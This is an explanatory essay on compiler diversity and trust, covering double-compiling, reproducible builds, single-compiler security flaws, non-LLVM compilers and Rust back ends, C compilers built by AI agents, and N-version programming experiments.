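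A match proves that the official binary corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read the source to see whether it is harmless. In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled, which Microsoft had not clearly documented. Wheeler says that double-compiling would not normally catch such behavior. A match also doesn't show that the compiler is free of bugs. A mismatch means that at least one of the conditions failed, possibly because of tampering or because somebody forgot to record a compiler option.

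Wheeler also considered the objection that separately written programs share errors. Two teams may well misread the same difficult part of a specification, but they are very unlikely to write the same self-reproducing attack by accident. The test could miss an ordinary bug that affected both compilers in the same way, but it isn't meant to find such bugs.

To escape detection, an attacker has to tamper with T as well as A, and the investigator can choose T after the attack. The defense requires a second compiler, so if a language has only one, somebody would first have to write another that can compile the first one's source.

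### Reproducible builds and tiny seeds

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Many builds are not reproducible for trivial reasons, such as including the time of compilation in the file. Wheeler describes reproducible builds as a precondition for double-compiling, which compares files byte by byte.

Reproducible builds also catch some attacks without a second compiler. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders altered the company's network-management software while its servers were compiling it. An outsider rebuilding that software from the real source would have got a different file from the one the company shipped. But if everyone uses the same altered compiler, they all get the same altered file, and comparing copies doesn't reveal the tampering.

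Another defense is to stop relying on large existing binaries. Developers start with a seed, a program small enough for a person to check directly in machine code. They use it to build a slightly larger tool, then a larger one, until they can compile GCC. One of the intermediate tools is GNU Mes, a small C compiler written for this purpose. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, reduced their seed to 357 bytes, though they still need an existing Linux kernel and a much larger helper program to run the process.

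Developers have also applied double-compiling to Mes. They built it on Guix, Nix and Debian using three major versions of GCC, and later with a small independent compiler, TinyCC. Every build produced a bit-for-bit identical binary. Wheeler welcomed this as the first public use of the method apart from his own, but thought it added only limited confidence. Three of the builds depended on GCC, and the distributions shared the Linux kernel and other basic software. An alteration in a shared part could have affected every build that relied on it.

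### Flaws in only one compiler

A second compiler can also protect people by having different weaknesses. One example involves the stack canary, a defense against the buffer overflows that Forrest and colleagues studied. The compiler places a secret value, the canary, between a function's local variables and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address will normally change the canary first, and the program checks for this before the function returns.

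On 64-bit Arm processors, GCC placed arrays whose size was set at run time where an overflow could reach saved values, including the return address, without touching the stack canary. Every release of GCC had the flaw when Arm registered it as CVE-2023-4039 in 2023. Arm also examined Clang and believed that it was unaffected, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4039 gcc* (2023). Programs for Apple's devices and most Android phones, which developers build mainly with Clang, therefore kept their protection. Linux programs that GCC had compiled for Arm servers lacked it, and their developers had to recompile them with a corrected version of GCC.

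The missing protection matters only if a program also has an overflow that an attacker can exploit. GCC's developers called it a missed hardening bug and not a vulnerability in itself, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-4039* (2023). The two compilers' canaries also differ on Intel-type processors, where *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) found that Clang's detected more overflows than GCC's.

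While working on the repair, Arm's engineers found another flaw in GCC. Its protection against the stack growing into other memory, which had helped persuade Fedora to keep GCC for Firefox, could also fail on 64-bit Arm, but only when a function call had thousands of arguments.

Clang was the weaker compiler in a case involving Kyber, the basis of ML-KEM, a US standard for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. If a program takes longer when a secret bit is 1 than when it is 0, an attacker can work out the bit by timing the program. Cryptographers therefore write constant-time code, which runs the same instructions whatever the secret is.

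Kyber has to turn each bit of a secret message into the number 0 or 1665. An "if" statement would do this but could leak the bit. The reference code instead copies the bit sixteen times to make a binary number, then combines that with 1665 using the AND operation, which keeps a binary digit only if both numbers have a 1 there. This gives 1665 for a 1 and 0 for a 0, using the same steps for both.

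At some settings, Clang's optimizer replaced this with the branch that the cryptographers had avoided. Purnal (2024), in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, reported that a test attack running on the same laptop recovered a full secret key in about ten minutes. OSV's *CVE-2024-36405*, the notice for a widely used library containing the code, lists only Clang 15 to 18 as causing the leak, so people who compiled the library with GCC seem to have avoided it. Most people who used Clang's ordinary high optimization settings also seem to have avoided it, because those builds usually ran a different version of the code.

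GCC won't always be the safer choice for cryptography. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) investigated how modern compilers undo constant-time protections, a problem that isn't specific to Clang. *Fun with flags* (2025) traced most leaks to a small set of optimization passes, which developers can turn off with compiler options with little loss of speed. In December 2025, Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* described a new built-in function that chooses between two values without a branch, so programmers no longer have to hope the optimizer won't change their code.

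Differential testing would have missed both the Kyber leak and GCC's canary flaw, because neither changes a program's normal output. The C standard has no rule about how long a program takes to run, so Clang compiled Kyber correctly by that standard.

### Two compilers for the Linux kernel

A second compiler is useful as a protection or a check only if it can compile the same software. For most of Linux's history, only GCC could compile the kernel, because its code used many GCC features that standard C lacks. Google and others spent years making the kernel work with Clang. Most Linux distributions still compile it with GCC, but Android and the servers of Google and Meta run kernels compiled with Clang.

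This work is never finished, because the kernel's developers keep adopting new compiler features. In 2018, kernels for Intel and AMD processors began to require "asm goto", which lets hand-written processor instructions jump to another place in a C function. Clang didn't support it until version 9, in September 2019, so in the meantime people using Clang had to patch the kernel.

Each compiler also needs its own version of every security feature. *Toolchain security features status update* (Cook, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared compilers' support for these features for kernel developers. For example, Clang could shuffle the layout of data structures by itself, GCC needed a plugin, and the Rust compiler lacked the feature.

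Ratiu (2021), writing for the software consultancy Collabora, contrasted the kernel with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which at the time supported only GCC. Distributions that preferred Clang had to keep GCC for glibc and a few other packages, switch to another library, or patch glibc themselves. Their patches tended to break with each new release.

Even a small repair could stall, as happened with a 2014 patch to remove a GCC-only feature from one of glibc's files. Another project shared the file, and the two copies no longer matched, so the maintainers wanted them reconciled first. The patch's author moved on to other work, and the problem was still there seven years later. Some programs also check which version of GCC is compiling them. Clang identifies itself as GCC 4 for compatibility, so these programs treat it as an outdated compiler and use their worst code.

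Supporting a second compiler reveals where a program relies on the first one's quirks. In *I hold a different opinion regarding the self-built compilation backend*, a thread on a Zig programming language forum, one commenter says that testing against several back ends is the only way to avoid this dependence, and gives the kernel's move to Clang as an example.

Some changes to the kernel made it safer with either compiler. Clang's developers had declined to support one GCC extension, variable-length arrays inside data structures, so the people adapting the kernel to Clang had to remove them. By the end of 2018 kernel developers had removed all other variable-length arrays too, mainly because they were slow and could overflow the stack. According to LWN's *A GCC -fstack-protector vulnerability on arm64* (2023), Kees Cook, who works on the kernel's security, pointed out that the kernel escaped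 the canary flaw of 2023 because it no longer used these arrays.

Linux distributions gained from a second compiler as well. In 2023 Fedora's developers were finding and fixing old C code that newer compilers would reject, while Gentoo's were getting packages to work with Clang. In the comment *Why Fedora and GCC only?*, fw (2023), who was involved in Fedora's work, praised Gentoo for sending its fixes to the original projects. Gentoo also looked for silent miscompilations differently from Fedora, so each group's work was a check on the other's.

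Clang also made KMSAN possible, a tool that detects when the kernel uses memory before setting its contents. KMSAN relies on checks that GCC couldn't insert. Kernel developers added it in late 2022, and it had already found more than 300 bugs during development. These bugs were in the kernel's own source, so fixing them also helped people who compile it with GCC.

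## Compilers that do not use LLVM, and what they mean for research

GCC is a useful check on Clang because the two have different optimizers. Fewer such alternatives may appear if most compiler researchers work inside LLVM, where ideas that fit its intermediate representation are much quicker to test.

In April 2021, Siddhesh, a member of the GCC community, wrote on GCC's mailing list that few of the computer science graduates they had met over the past decade had started with GCC, and none of the recent ones worked on it. Many students assumed that GCC's developers were only maintaining it. Siddhesh's main explanation was that LLVM works as a library, so another program can call just the parts it needs. GCC's leaders had resisted that design because they feared companies would build proprietary compilers on top of GCC. This is one person's impression, but it fits the incentives.

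The usual reply is that many compilers do not use LLVM. In *LLVM ist a mess*, donio (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, saw signs of a slow move away from it, citing Go, the back end that Zig's developers were writing, and ACO, which compiles graphics programs for AMD chips. Others in the thread pointed out that Mesa, the graphics project that includes ACO, still used LLVM in many places.

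### Ten compilers outside LLVM

These are the best-known compilers and groups of compilers with their own back ends:

| Compiler | What it compiles | Processors | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | C, C++, Fortran, Ada and others | Dozens of types, including rare embedded chips | Most Linux distributions |
| Microsoft's C++ compiler | C and C++ | Intel, AMD and ARM | Windows and much commercial Windows software |
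| Go's compiler | Go | Intel, AMD, ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and others | Docker, Kubernetes and many cloud services |
| HotSpot | Java, Kotlin and Scala | Intel, AMD, ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and IBM mainframes | Banks, retailers and most other large users of Java |
| .NET | C#, F# and Visual Basic | Intel, AMD and ARM | Business software and websites |
| OCaml's compiler | OCaml | Intel, AMD, ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and IBM mainframes | The trading firm Jane Street, among others |
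| GHC | Haskell | Intel, AMD, ARM, PowerPC and RISC-V | A small number of companies |
| V8, JavaScriptCore and SpiderMonkey | JavaScript and WebAssembly | Intel, AMD, ARM and others | Every major browser |
| Cranelift | WebAssembly and some Rust programs | Intel, AMD, ARM, RISC-V and IBM mainframes | Cloud companies that run WebAssembly |
| Zig's own back ends | Zig | Intel and AMD, with ARM less complete | Developers testing their programs |

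The reply is therefore largely correct. Businesses depend on all of these except Zig's back ends, which programmers mostly use while writing and testing code. Zig has normally used LLVM for finished programs.

But six of the ten were already in use when LLVM had its first public release in October 2003: GCC, Microsoft's compiler, HotSpot, .NET, OCaml's compiler and GHC. Their survival is weak evidence that anyone could start a similar project today. Most prominent languages designed since then to produce fast machine code have relied on LLVM, with Go the main exception. Swift, Julia and Zig began with LLVM, and Rust switched to it from its own code generator years before its first stable release in 2015.

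Go's designers considered LLVM and rejected it as too large and slow. They also wanted programs to run hundreds of thousands of tasks at once, each with a tiny stack that grows when necessary. To enlarge a stack, Go copies it to a bigger space and updates every pointer into it, which requires close support from the compiler. LLVM was built around the fixed stacks that C uses. The designers could avoid LLVM because they could start from another compiler they already had, descended from one Ken Thompson had written at Bell Labs. Without it, they might have settled for fixed stacks.

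Developers of JavaScript engines have a different reason to avoid LLVM. Their engines compile a page's scripts while the user waits, so a slow compiler can take up more time than its faster code saves. Apple's JavaScriptCore used LLVM for its most heavily used functions from 2014, but Apple replaced it in 2016 with its own back end to cut compilation time. *TPDE* (Schwarz, Kamm and Engelke, 2025) lists several other systems that moved away from LLVM to compile faster, and adds that writing a back end takes substantial effort, and more for each new type of processor. Unlike Google, Apple and Microsoft, most people with a new idea can't pay for that work.

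GCC is still actively developed. In *GCC 16.1 Released*, Biener (2026) announced experimental support for several features of C++26, the newest version of C++. The release also added a front end for Algol 68, a language from the 1960s. GCC still supports some processors that LLVM doesn't. OSnews readers mentioned SuperH, a family of embedded chips, but noted that LLVM had gained support for the old Motorola 68000 family.

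### Choosing a compiler for Rust

Most of the variety in the table is between languages. A company starting a new project can avoid LLVM by writing it in Go or Java, but a company with a million lines of Rust would have to rewrite them in another language. The total number of back ends is therefore a poor guide to that company's options. C++ programmers can choose among GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler, but OCaml programmers have only one compiler, and in late 2026 Rust programmers also had only one for most practical purposes.

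*Gccrs after libcore* (Corbet, 2025) reports on a talk by Pierre-Emmanuel Patry, who is writing a second Rust compiler. Patry said that many people were waiting for a GCC-based compiler before adopting Rust, some because they already used GCC and preferred it. A second compiler also gives people more confidence that a language will last.

The Rust compiler, rustc, first checks a program and translates it into its own intermediate representation. It then hands the program to a back end, normally LLVM. There are several ways to replace some or all of this:

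| Option | Front end | Back end | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Rust | rustc | LLVM | The default for production |
| Cranelift | rustc | Cranelift | Optional in Rust's experimental nightly builds since October 2023 |
| rustc_codegen_gcc | rustc | GCC | Could compile rustc itself on 64-bit ARM by November 2026 |
| gccrs | New | GCC | Experimental |

Cranelift started as the back end of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly outside a browser. Its developers put fast compilation ahead of fast compiled programs, so it suits programmers who recompile every few minutes. In *Cranelift code generation comes to Rust*, Alden (2024) compiled Cranelift's own source with Cranelift and with LLVM. The Cranelift build took 29.6 seconds, against 37.5 for LLVM, and used about 40 percent less processor time. One programmer, known as bjorn3, wrote more than 3,000 of the roughly 4,000 changes to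 the code that connects Cranelift to rustc, the Rust compiler. In 2025 the Rust project made it a goal to get this back end ready for production.

rustc_codegen_gcc sends the same checked program to GCC. It can reach processors that LLVM doesn't support, and it gives Rust programs GCC's optimizations. Antoyo (2026), in *Progress Report #44*, announced the ARM milestone on 3 November. Compiling rustc is a demanding test, because it is one of the largest Rust programs. The report also lists six changes that exist only in the developers' own copy of GCC, against one that GCC's maintainers had accepted. Most of the six extend libgccjit, which lets other programs call GCC as a library. GCC has thus partly acquired the design that Siddhesh thought it lacked, but it still doesn't meet all of Rust's needs. The Rust Blog (2026) includes more automatic testing of this back end among the project's goals.

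Replacing the back end protects against only some bugs. A Rust program compiled with rustc's GCC back end would have avoided LLVM's faulty treatment of infinite loops, but it would still be exposed to mistakes in rustc's front end, which all three versions of rustc share.

gccrs is an independent implementation of the language, so it could reveal mistakes in both halves. It is also the least complete. In January 2026 gccrs (2026) could not yet compile "core", the part of Rust's standard library that every ordinary program needs. By the end of February gccrs was one unresolved import away from starting to check core's types. In March gccrs organized its remaining work into three milestones: a compiler for small embedded programs, one for the Linux kernel's Rust code, and one for general use. Its goal for 2026, according to LWN, was "to be able to mis-compile the kernel". Its developers wanted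 it to accept the kernel's code, but did not promise that the result would work.

The compiler mrustc translates Rust into C and skips most of the checks that make Rust safe. People use it mainly to build rustc without an existing rustc binary. Thompson's worry was about having to trust such a binary.

### Research on other designs

Cranelift's optimizer has a design that doesn't fit easily into LLVM. LLVM's passes run one after another, so an early change can prevent a later optimization.

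Suppose a program contains (x × 2) / 2, and the compiler has proved that doubling x cannot overflow. One pass replaces x × 2 with a shift of one binary place, because a shift is faster. A later pass looks for a multiplication followed by a division by the same number, but the multiplication is gone, so the division stays. If the passes had run in the opposite order, the whole expression would have become x.

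Choosing the order in which a compiler runs its passes is called the phase-ordering problem. Alden counted 96 passes in LLVM's documentation and 372 in GCC. Even if a compiler ran 96 passes once each, there would be about 10¹⁵⁰ possible orders, so programmers rely on experience to choose one.

Cranelift adds alternatives instead of overwriting the program. It stores them in an equality graph, or e-graph, which groups expressions that have the same value. For the example above, the steps are:

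1. The graph starts with one group containing x × 2 and another containing that group divided by 2.
2. A rule adds the shift to the first group and leaves the multiplication there.
3. Another rule still finds the multiplication, so it adds x to the second group.
4. Cranelift picks the cheapest member of the second group, which is x.

The order of the rules no longer affects the result if the compiler keeps applying them until they add nothing new. The hard part is now the last step, finding the fastest combination in a large graph. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method is quick in every case, and Cranelift uses rules of thumb. The graph can also become enormous, so Cranelift limits how much work it does on it.

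Researchers proposed this approach, called equality saturation, in 2009, but it took more than a decade to reach a production compiler. LLVM's dominance may be one reason, and another is that equality saturation uses a lot of memory and time. Alden cites a 2020 comparison in which Cranelift compiled about ten times as fast as LLVM and produced code that ran about half as fast on some tests. Cranelift didn't yet use the graph then, so those figures don't measure the graph's effect.

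#### Copy-and-patch

In 2021, Haoran Xu and Fredrik Kjolstad of Stanford University published an even quicker method called copy-and-patch. It uses a large collection of short machine-code templates, prepared in advance with gaps for the details, whereas most compilers work out machine instructions each time they compile a program.

One template might add a constant to a number, with a gap where the constant goes. When a program contains x + 5, the compiler copies that template and writes 5 into the gap. It does the same for the next operation and joins the pieces together. Python's experimental just-in-time compiler, added in 2024, uses this method.

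The templates are finished machine code, so the compiler can't easily adapt one to the templates around it. Each takes its inputs from fixed registers, the small storage slots inside the processor, and the program spends a lot of time moving values between registers.

#### TPDE

Schwarz and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich designed TPDE to avoid most of those moves. Its first pass over a function finds how long the program needs each value. A single second pass then chooses the instructions, assigns the registers and writes the machine code. LLVM does these jobs in separate stages and repeatedly rewrites its data between them.

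Schwarz and colleagues built a back end with TPDE that reads LLVM's own intermediate representation, and put it inside Clang. They compared it with LLVM's quickest setting, which does almost no optimization, and with a copy-and-patch compiler for the same representation. These were the averages on an Intel processor for SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of test programs:

| Back end | Compilation speed | Speed of the compiled programs | Size of the compiled programs |
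|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM, quickest setting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy-and-patch | 18.6 times as fast | 2.38 times slower | 4.44 times as large |
| TPDE | 12.15 times as fast | Within 9 percent | 1.43 times as large |

Across the individual programs and two types of processor, TPDE's back end ran 8 to 24 times as fast as LLVM's. Clang spends most of its time reading and checking C++, so a complete compilation became only about 17 percent faster, as the back end's share of the total fell from 15 percent to 2 percent. Programs compiled at LLVM's lowest level of real optimization ran 1.54 times as fast as TPDE's on Intel and 1.77 times as fast on ARM. TPDE would therefore be useful for testing changes during development, but not for preparing a release.

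To build TPDE, Schwarz and colleagues needed a sequence of instructions for every operation on each type of processor. They described most operations in C, compiled these descriptions with Clang and LLVM, and wrote a tool that turned the result into parts of TPDE. An earlier version without this tool had about 12,800 lines of code, of which 11,600 were specific to one type of processor. The new version has 7,500 lines, of which 1,700 are specific to a processor, and adding ARM support took only days.

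LLVM names its instructions inconsistently, so part of the conversion needed manual work. TPDE also spends 14 percent of its time preparing LLVM's data, which is slow to read. The Umbra database has its own, simpler representation, with which TPDE matched a specialized code generator in speed using 3,600 lines of code instead of 11,000.

TPDE and copy-and-patch don't make users fully independent of LLVM, because LLVM's mistakes can end up in the code they generate. If LLVM miscompiled TPDE's C description of an operation, the error would appear in every program that used that operation.

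### The same complaint about operating systems

Researchers complained about dominant platforms in operating systems before they did so in compilers. Rob Pike, who worked on Plan 9, Bell Labs' intended successor to Unix, argued in his 2000 talk *Systems Software Research is Irrelevant* that academics had mostly stopped building new systems and turned to measuring existing ones. He said students now knew only Unix and its usual tools, whereas twenty years earlier they would have used several quite different systems.

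Pike also said that a new operating system has to handle the network protocols, file formats and programming interfaces that everyone already uses, or nobody can work with it. He estimated that meeting such standards took 90 to 95 percent of the work on Plan 9, leaving at most a tenth for new ideas.

Timothy Roscoe of ETH Zurich made a related complaint in a 2021 keynote to two leading computer systems conferences. Roscoe said that few of the papers still dealt with operating system design, and that most of those took Linux for granted. But a modern computer contains many small processors that run their makers' private code and that Linux doesn't control, so researchers who only modify Linux never study how to manage the whole machine.

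Roscoe's argument applies less well to compilers, because chip makers are among LLVM's largest contributors and add support for their new hardware themselves. Pike's applies better, since someone with a new compiler must also support existing languages, file formats and debugging tools before anyone can test it on real programs. Neither talk can show what researchers would have built if Unix and Linux had been less popular.

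Pike's own career is a partial counterexample. He went on to help design Go at Google, and its designers avoided LLVM by using a compiler from Plan 9, an operating system few people ever used. Go became one of the most successful new languages of the following decade.

### What researchers gain from a shared platform

A popular platform also helps researchers reach users quickly. In 2012 Konstantin Serebryany and colleagues at Google published AddressSanitizer, a tool built on LLVM that finds memory errors such as buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs. It surrounds each piece of memory with forbidden zones and checks every access as the program runs. It soon found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium. GCC's developers added their own version in 2013, which brought the idea to people who did not use LLVM.

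TPDE benefited in the same way. Because it reads LLVM's representation, Schwarz and colleagues could test it on large C and C++ programs without writing a front end for either language, and anyone whose compiler produces that representation can try it. A research compiler with its own language would have been limited to small examples.

These advantages can steer research toward LLVM even when nobody thinks it has the best design. Suppose a doctoral student can test an idea inside LLVM in three months, but needs two years to test one outside it because the student must also build the rest of the compiler. In four years the student can test sixteen ideas in LLVM or two outside it. If one in twenty ideas succeeds in LLVM and one in four succeeds outside it, the student can expect 0.8 successes from LLVM and 0.5 from outside. LLVM is the better choice for the student's career, although each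 outside idea is five times as likely to work.

The result depends heavily on the two-year estimate. If AI could build the routine parts of a compiler and cut the time to six months, the student could test eight outside ideas and expect two successes.

### The C compiler that AI agents wrote

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an attempt at Anthropic to find out how much AI agents could build alone. In early 2026, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler without internet access. The agents shared a set of files, and each claimed a task by writing a note that the others could see. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000.

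The agents stalled when they reached the Linux kernel because each one hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel ran properly, the new compiler had handled its files correctly, and if it failed, at least one of those files was miscompiled. An agent could then narrow the search by handing some of them back to GCC. With one miscompiled file among 2,000, halving the number of candidates each time would find it in about 11 attempts. Different agents could now look for bugs in different files.

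The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, and databases such as SQLite and PostgreSQL. It also passed 99 percent of most standard test suites. But it used GCC to compile a small part of the kernel that x86 machines need at startup, and its own assembler and linker were still unreliable. Even with all its optimizations on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with none. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before.

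#### What other testers found

John Regehr's group, which developed Csmith, also wrote YARPGen, a similar tool that predicts the correct output of each program it generates. Before Regehr began, someone else had tried both tools on the new compiler, which miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen, shortened each failing program to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the compiler bug.

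One of the bugs made the compiler sometimes calculate −8 when negating an unsigned 8. In C, the result should be 4,294,967,288, because an unsigned number can't be negative and the value wraps round. Other bugs came from mixing 32-bit and 64-bit numbers incorrectly.

After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 from Csmith produced no miscompilation. If the tests were independent, 200,000 successes would put the failure rate below roughly 1 in 67,000 with 95 percent confidence, compared with about 1 in 7 in the first Csmith run. This bound applies only to the kinds of program Csmith generates, and Regehr expected more bugs in other parts of the language.

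Regehr thought the result impressive in some ways, since many programmers couldn't write such a compiler in six months. The repairs also showed that the compiler worked on more than the agents' own tests. But its bugs were basic ones, the sort a person makes by not reading the C standard carefully. Testers of GCC and LLVM mostly find bugs in optimizers, and this compiler hardly optimized at all. Regehr concluded that it wasn't even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers.

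Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) tested the compiler on examples from a book about the C standard and reached a similar view. The compiler handled many rare features correctly, but accepted programs that it should have rejected, such as those that declare the same variable twice or do arithmetic on a whole data structure. The blog suggested that this was because the model had learned from code that compiles, which contains few such mistakes. It also found that the compiler's code for avoiding repeated calculations, a common optimization, had no effect on the few programs tested.

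shbhmrzd (2026) tested a function that called itself 10 million times. It crashed when compiled with Claude's compiler and with GCC's optimizations off, but survived with them on, because GCC had removed some of the calls and used less of the stack.

#### Is it an independent compiler?

In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), LLVM co-founder Chris Lattner reviewed the compiler's source code and design history and concluded that its design resembled LLVM's and contained nothing new. It even used some of LLVM's names for instructions and passes. Lattner thought Claude had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and he didn't object, because he had learned from GCC while building Clang.

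This compiler is therefore at best a borderline case of an independent implementation. The agents also checked their work against GCC, so they may have copied some of its mistakes. The compiler's early failures, however, were not copied from GCC. Regehr doubted that the group had ever found a bug of that kind in GCC.

Lattner distinguished implementing a known design from inventing a new one. Agents work well when they can use tests to check their work, but no tests exist for an idea nobody has had yet. This weakens the hope that AI will widen compiler research by itself. Agents can still help a doctoral student who already has an idea and needs the rest of the compiler built.

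#### Falling prices

Later projects cost far less. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had agents write another C compiler in Rust using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model. They prohibited the agents from translating or linking code from Clang or LLVM. The agents produced 219,676 lines in 123.4 hours. Using the model cost $44.38, about 1/450 of Anthropic's bill, not counting the researchers' time or the computers that ran the tests.

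At first this compiler handled 61 of 100 Csmith programs correctly. After repairs it handled 93, and the other seven also timed out under Clang. Because the agents used the same 100 programs to repair it, the second result is much weaker evidence than Regehr's overnight runs on new programs. Even this compiler stayed close to LLVM, because the researchers required it to accept Clang's commands and be able to export LLVM's intermediate representation.

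The saving matters most to people with small languages, who have usually needed LLVM to get fast programs. In *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI*, Biggar described how Claude Code wrote a compiler from scratch for the language Darklang. On Biggar's tests, its programs ran 3.89 times slower than Rust's, while programs from OCaml's compiler, which has had decades of work, ran 3.31 times slower. The tests are small programs, and a compiler that does well on them can still do badly on large ones.

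At Anthropic's price, a separate compiler for each of the ten languages in the earlier example would cost about $200,000 in total. A bug in one compiler would affect only that language, but each language's developers would have to write and maintain their own optimizer, the part the agents did worst. In machine learning, the developers of TVM, a shared compiler, argue that agents still need a common foundation. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes them as saying that agents shouldn't have to reinvent the compiler every time they speed up a program, since each attempt costs time and money. They have an interest in saying so, but Carlini's agents did spend much of their budget rebuilding things that GCC already had.

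#### Finding the mistakes

A compiler that is quick to write is useful only if its bugs are also easy to find. In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write a small operating system and the assembler, C compiler and linker that build it. The operating system and its two simple programming languages took 35 minutes, while the assembler, compiler and linker took 6.2 hours and accounted for 91 of the system's 113 defects. In 45 of the 113 cases, nothing reported an error.

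One bug in the assembler went unnoticed for a long time. The assembler dropped a number from an instruction that programs used to find items in a list. Programs wrote to the wrong place and later read from the same wrong place, so they seemed to work. The agent discovered the bug only when a program looked in the wrong place for an item in a list created by the Linux kernel, which somebody else had written.

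Monperrus used GCC once, to compile the first version of the compiler. That version compiled its own source, the result compiled the source again, and the last two versions were identical. Monperrus took this as proof that the final compiler no longer depended on GCC. A compiler compromised by Thompson's attack would pass the same test, although nobody could plausibly have altered GCC in advance to recognize a compiler that didn't exist yet.

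Mathematical proof offers stronger protection. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested Axon, a compiler written by a coding agent under a person's supervision for a small language. Each time Axon optimizes a program, it also produces a certificate, a step-by-step argument that the new version does the same thing as the old one. If a separate checker finds a gap in the argument, Axon keeps the old version, so a faulty optimization leaves the program without the speedup but doesn't make it wrong.

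The agent proved the checker correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs don't cover the parts that read the source text and print the final instructions, or the description of how the processor behaves. Rinard's system tested these with random programs, and also looked for certificates that the checker rejected. Most of the first programs revealed a defect or a rejected certificate. After an agent made a modest number of repairs, new random programs revealed neither.

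## Do separately written programs fail separately?

AI agents can now write a rough second compiler in days, but a second version of a program is useful as a backup only if it keeps working when the first one fails. The first section's model assumed that flaws in different implementations are independent. If its four implementations always had flaws at the same time, the chance of losing every machine would be 0.1, the same as with one implementation.

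Aircraft carry spare hardware because identical parts rarely wear out at the same moment, but copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. In the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA proposed a remedy, N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer.

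Suppose each of three versions fails on a fraction p of inputs. The vote fails when at least two versions fail, which has probability 3p²(1−p) + p³ if they fail independently. If p is one in a thousand, the vote fails on about three inputs in a million, and a single version fails more than 300 times as often. Avizienis called the independence of the teams' mistakes the "fundamental conjecture" of the method, and hoped that voting would let companies spend less on testing each version.

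### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 of their students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine the same specification, for software that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The program reads a set of points from a radar and checks 15 conditions, such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given size. It then works out 241 true-or-false values, one of which is the decision to launch.

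Each student wrote a version in Pascal and tested it. Knight and Leveson accepted a program once it had handled 200 sample inputs correctly, with different samples for each program so that the acceptance test would not remove the same mistake from all of them. Then they ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, chosen to resemble real use, and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 values was wrong.

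Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) uses each program's failure rate to estimate that, if the programs failed independently, two or more would fail together on about 127 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255. Chance would typically move the count by only about 11 in either direction, so it can't explain the difference.

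Copying is also unlikely to explain the correlated failures. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), pointed out that the two groups of students, at Virginia and Irvine, were 3,000 miles apart, and that all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. An Irvine student with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a Virginia student with none. Many of the mistakes looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same unusual inputs exposed them.

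Voting still helped, as the average group of three programs failed on 0.004 percent of inputs, about 17 times less often than the average single program. If programs had failed independently at the average single-program rate, groups of three would have failed on about 0.00015 percent of inputs, 27 times less often than they did.

### The dispute

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment over the next few years. They saw N-version programming as a disciplined process and thought the experiment had tested a classroom exercise, with a six-page specification, no required development method and too little testing. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He cited a UCLA experiment with Honeywell in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages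 and removed 82 faults before acceptance. Only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no failure rates, so nobody could tell whether its programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also dictated algorithms, variables and points at which the programs had to compare intermediate results, which left the teams little room to differ. Tests after acceptance found five more faults, including another identical pair, so the earlier testing had not been especially good at removing shared mistakes.

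Joseph raised a better objection, about what counts as failure. Knight and Leveson counted three different wrong answers from three versions as a failure of the whole system, but in that case the computer can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that stops has also failed, since the extra versions are there to keep it running. Each position is reasonable for some uses. A system that controls an aircraft in flight has to keep producing answers. The researchers who compared compilers with Csmith only needed the compilers to disagree when one was wrong, and they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

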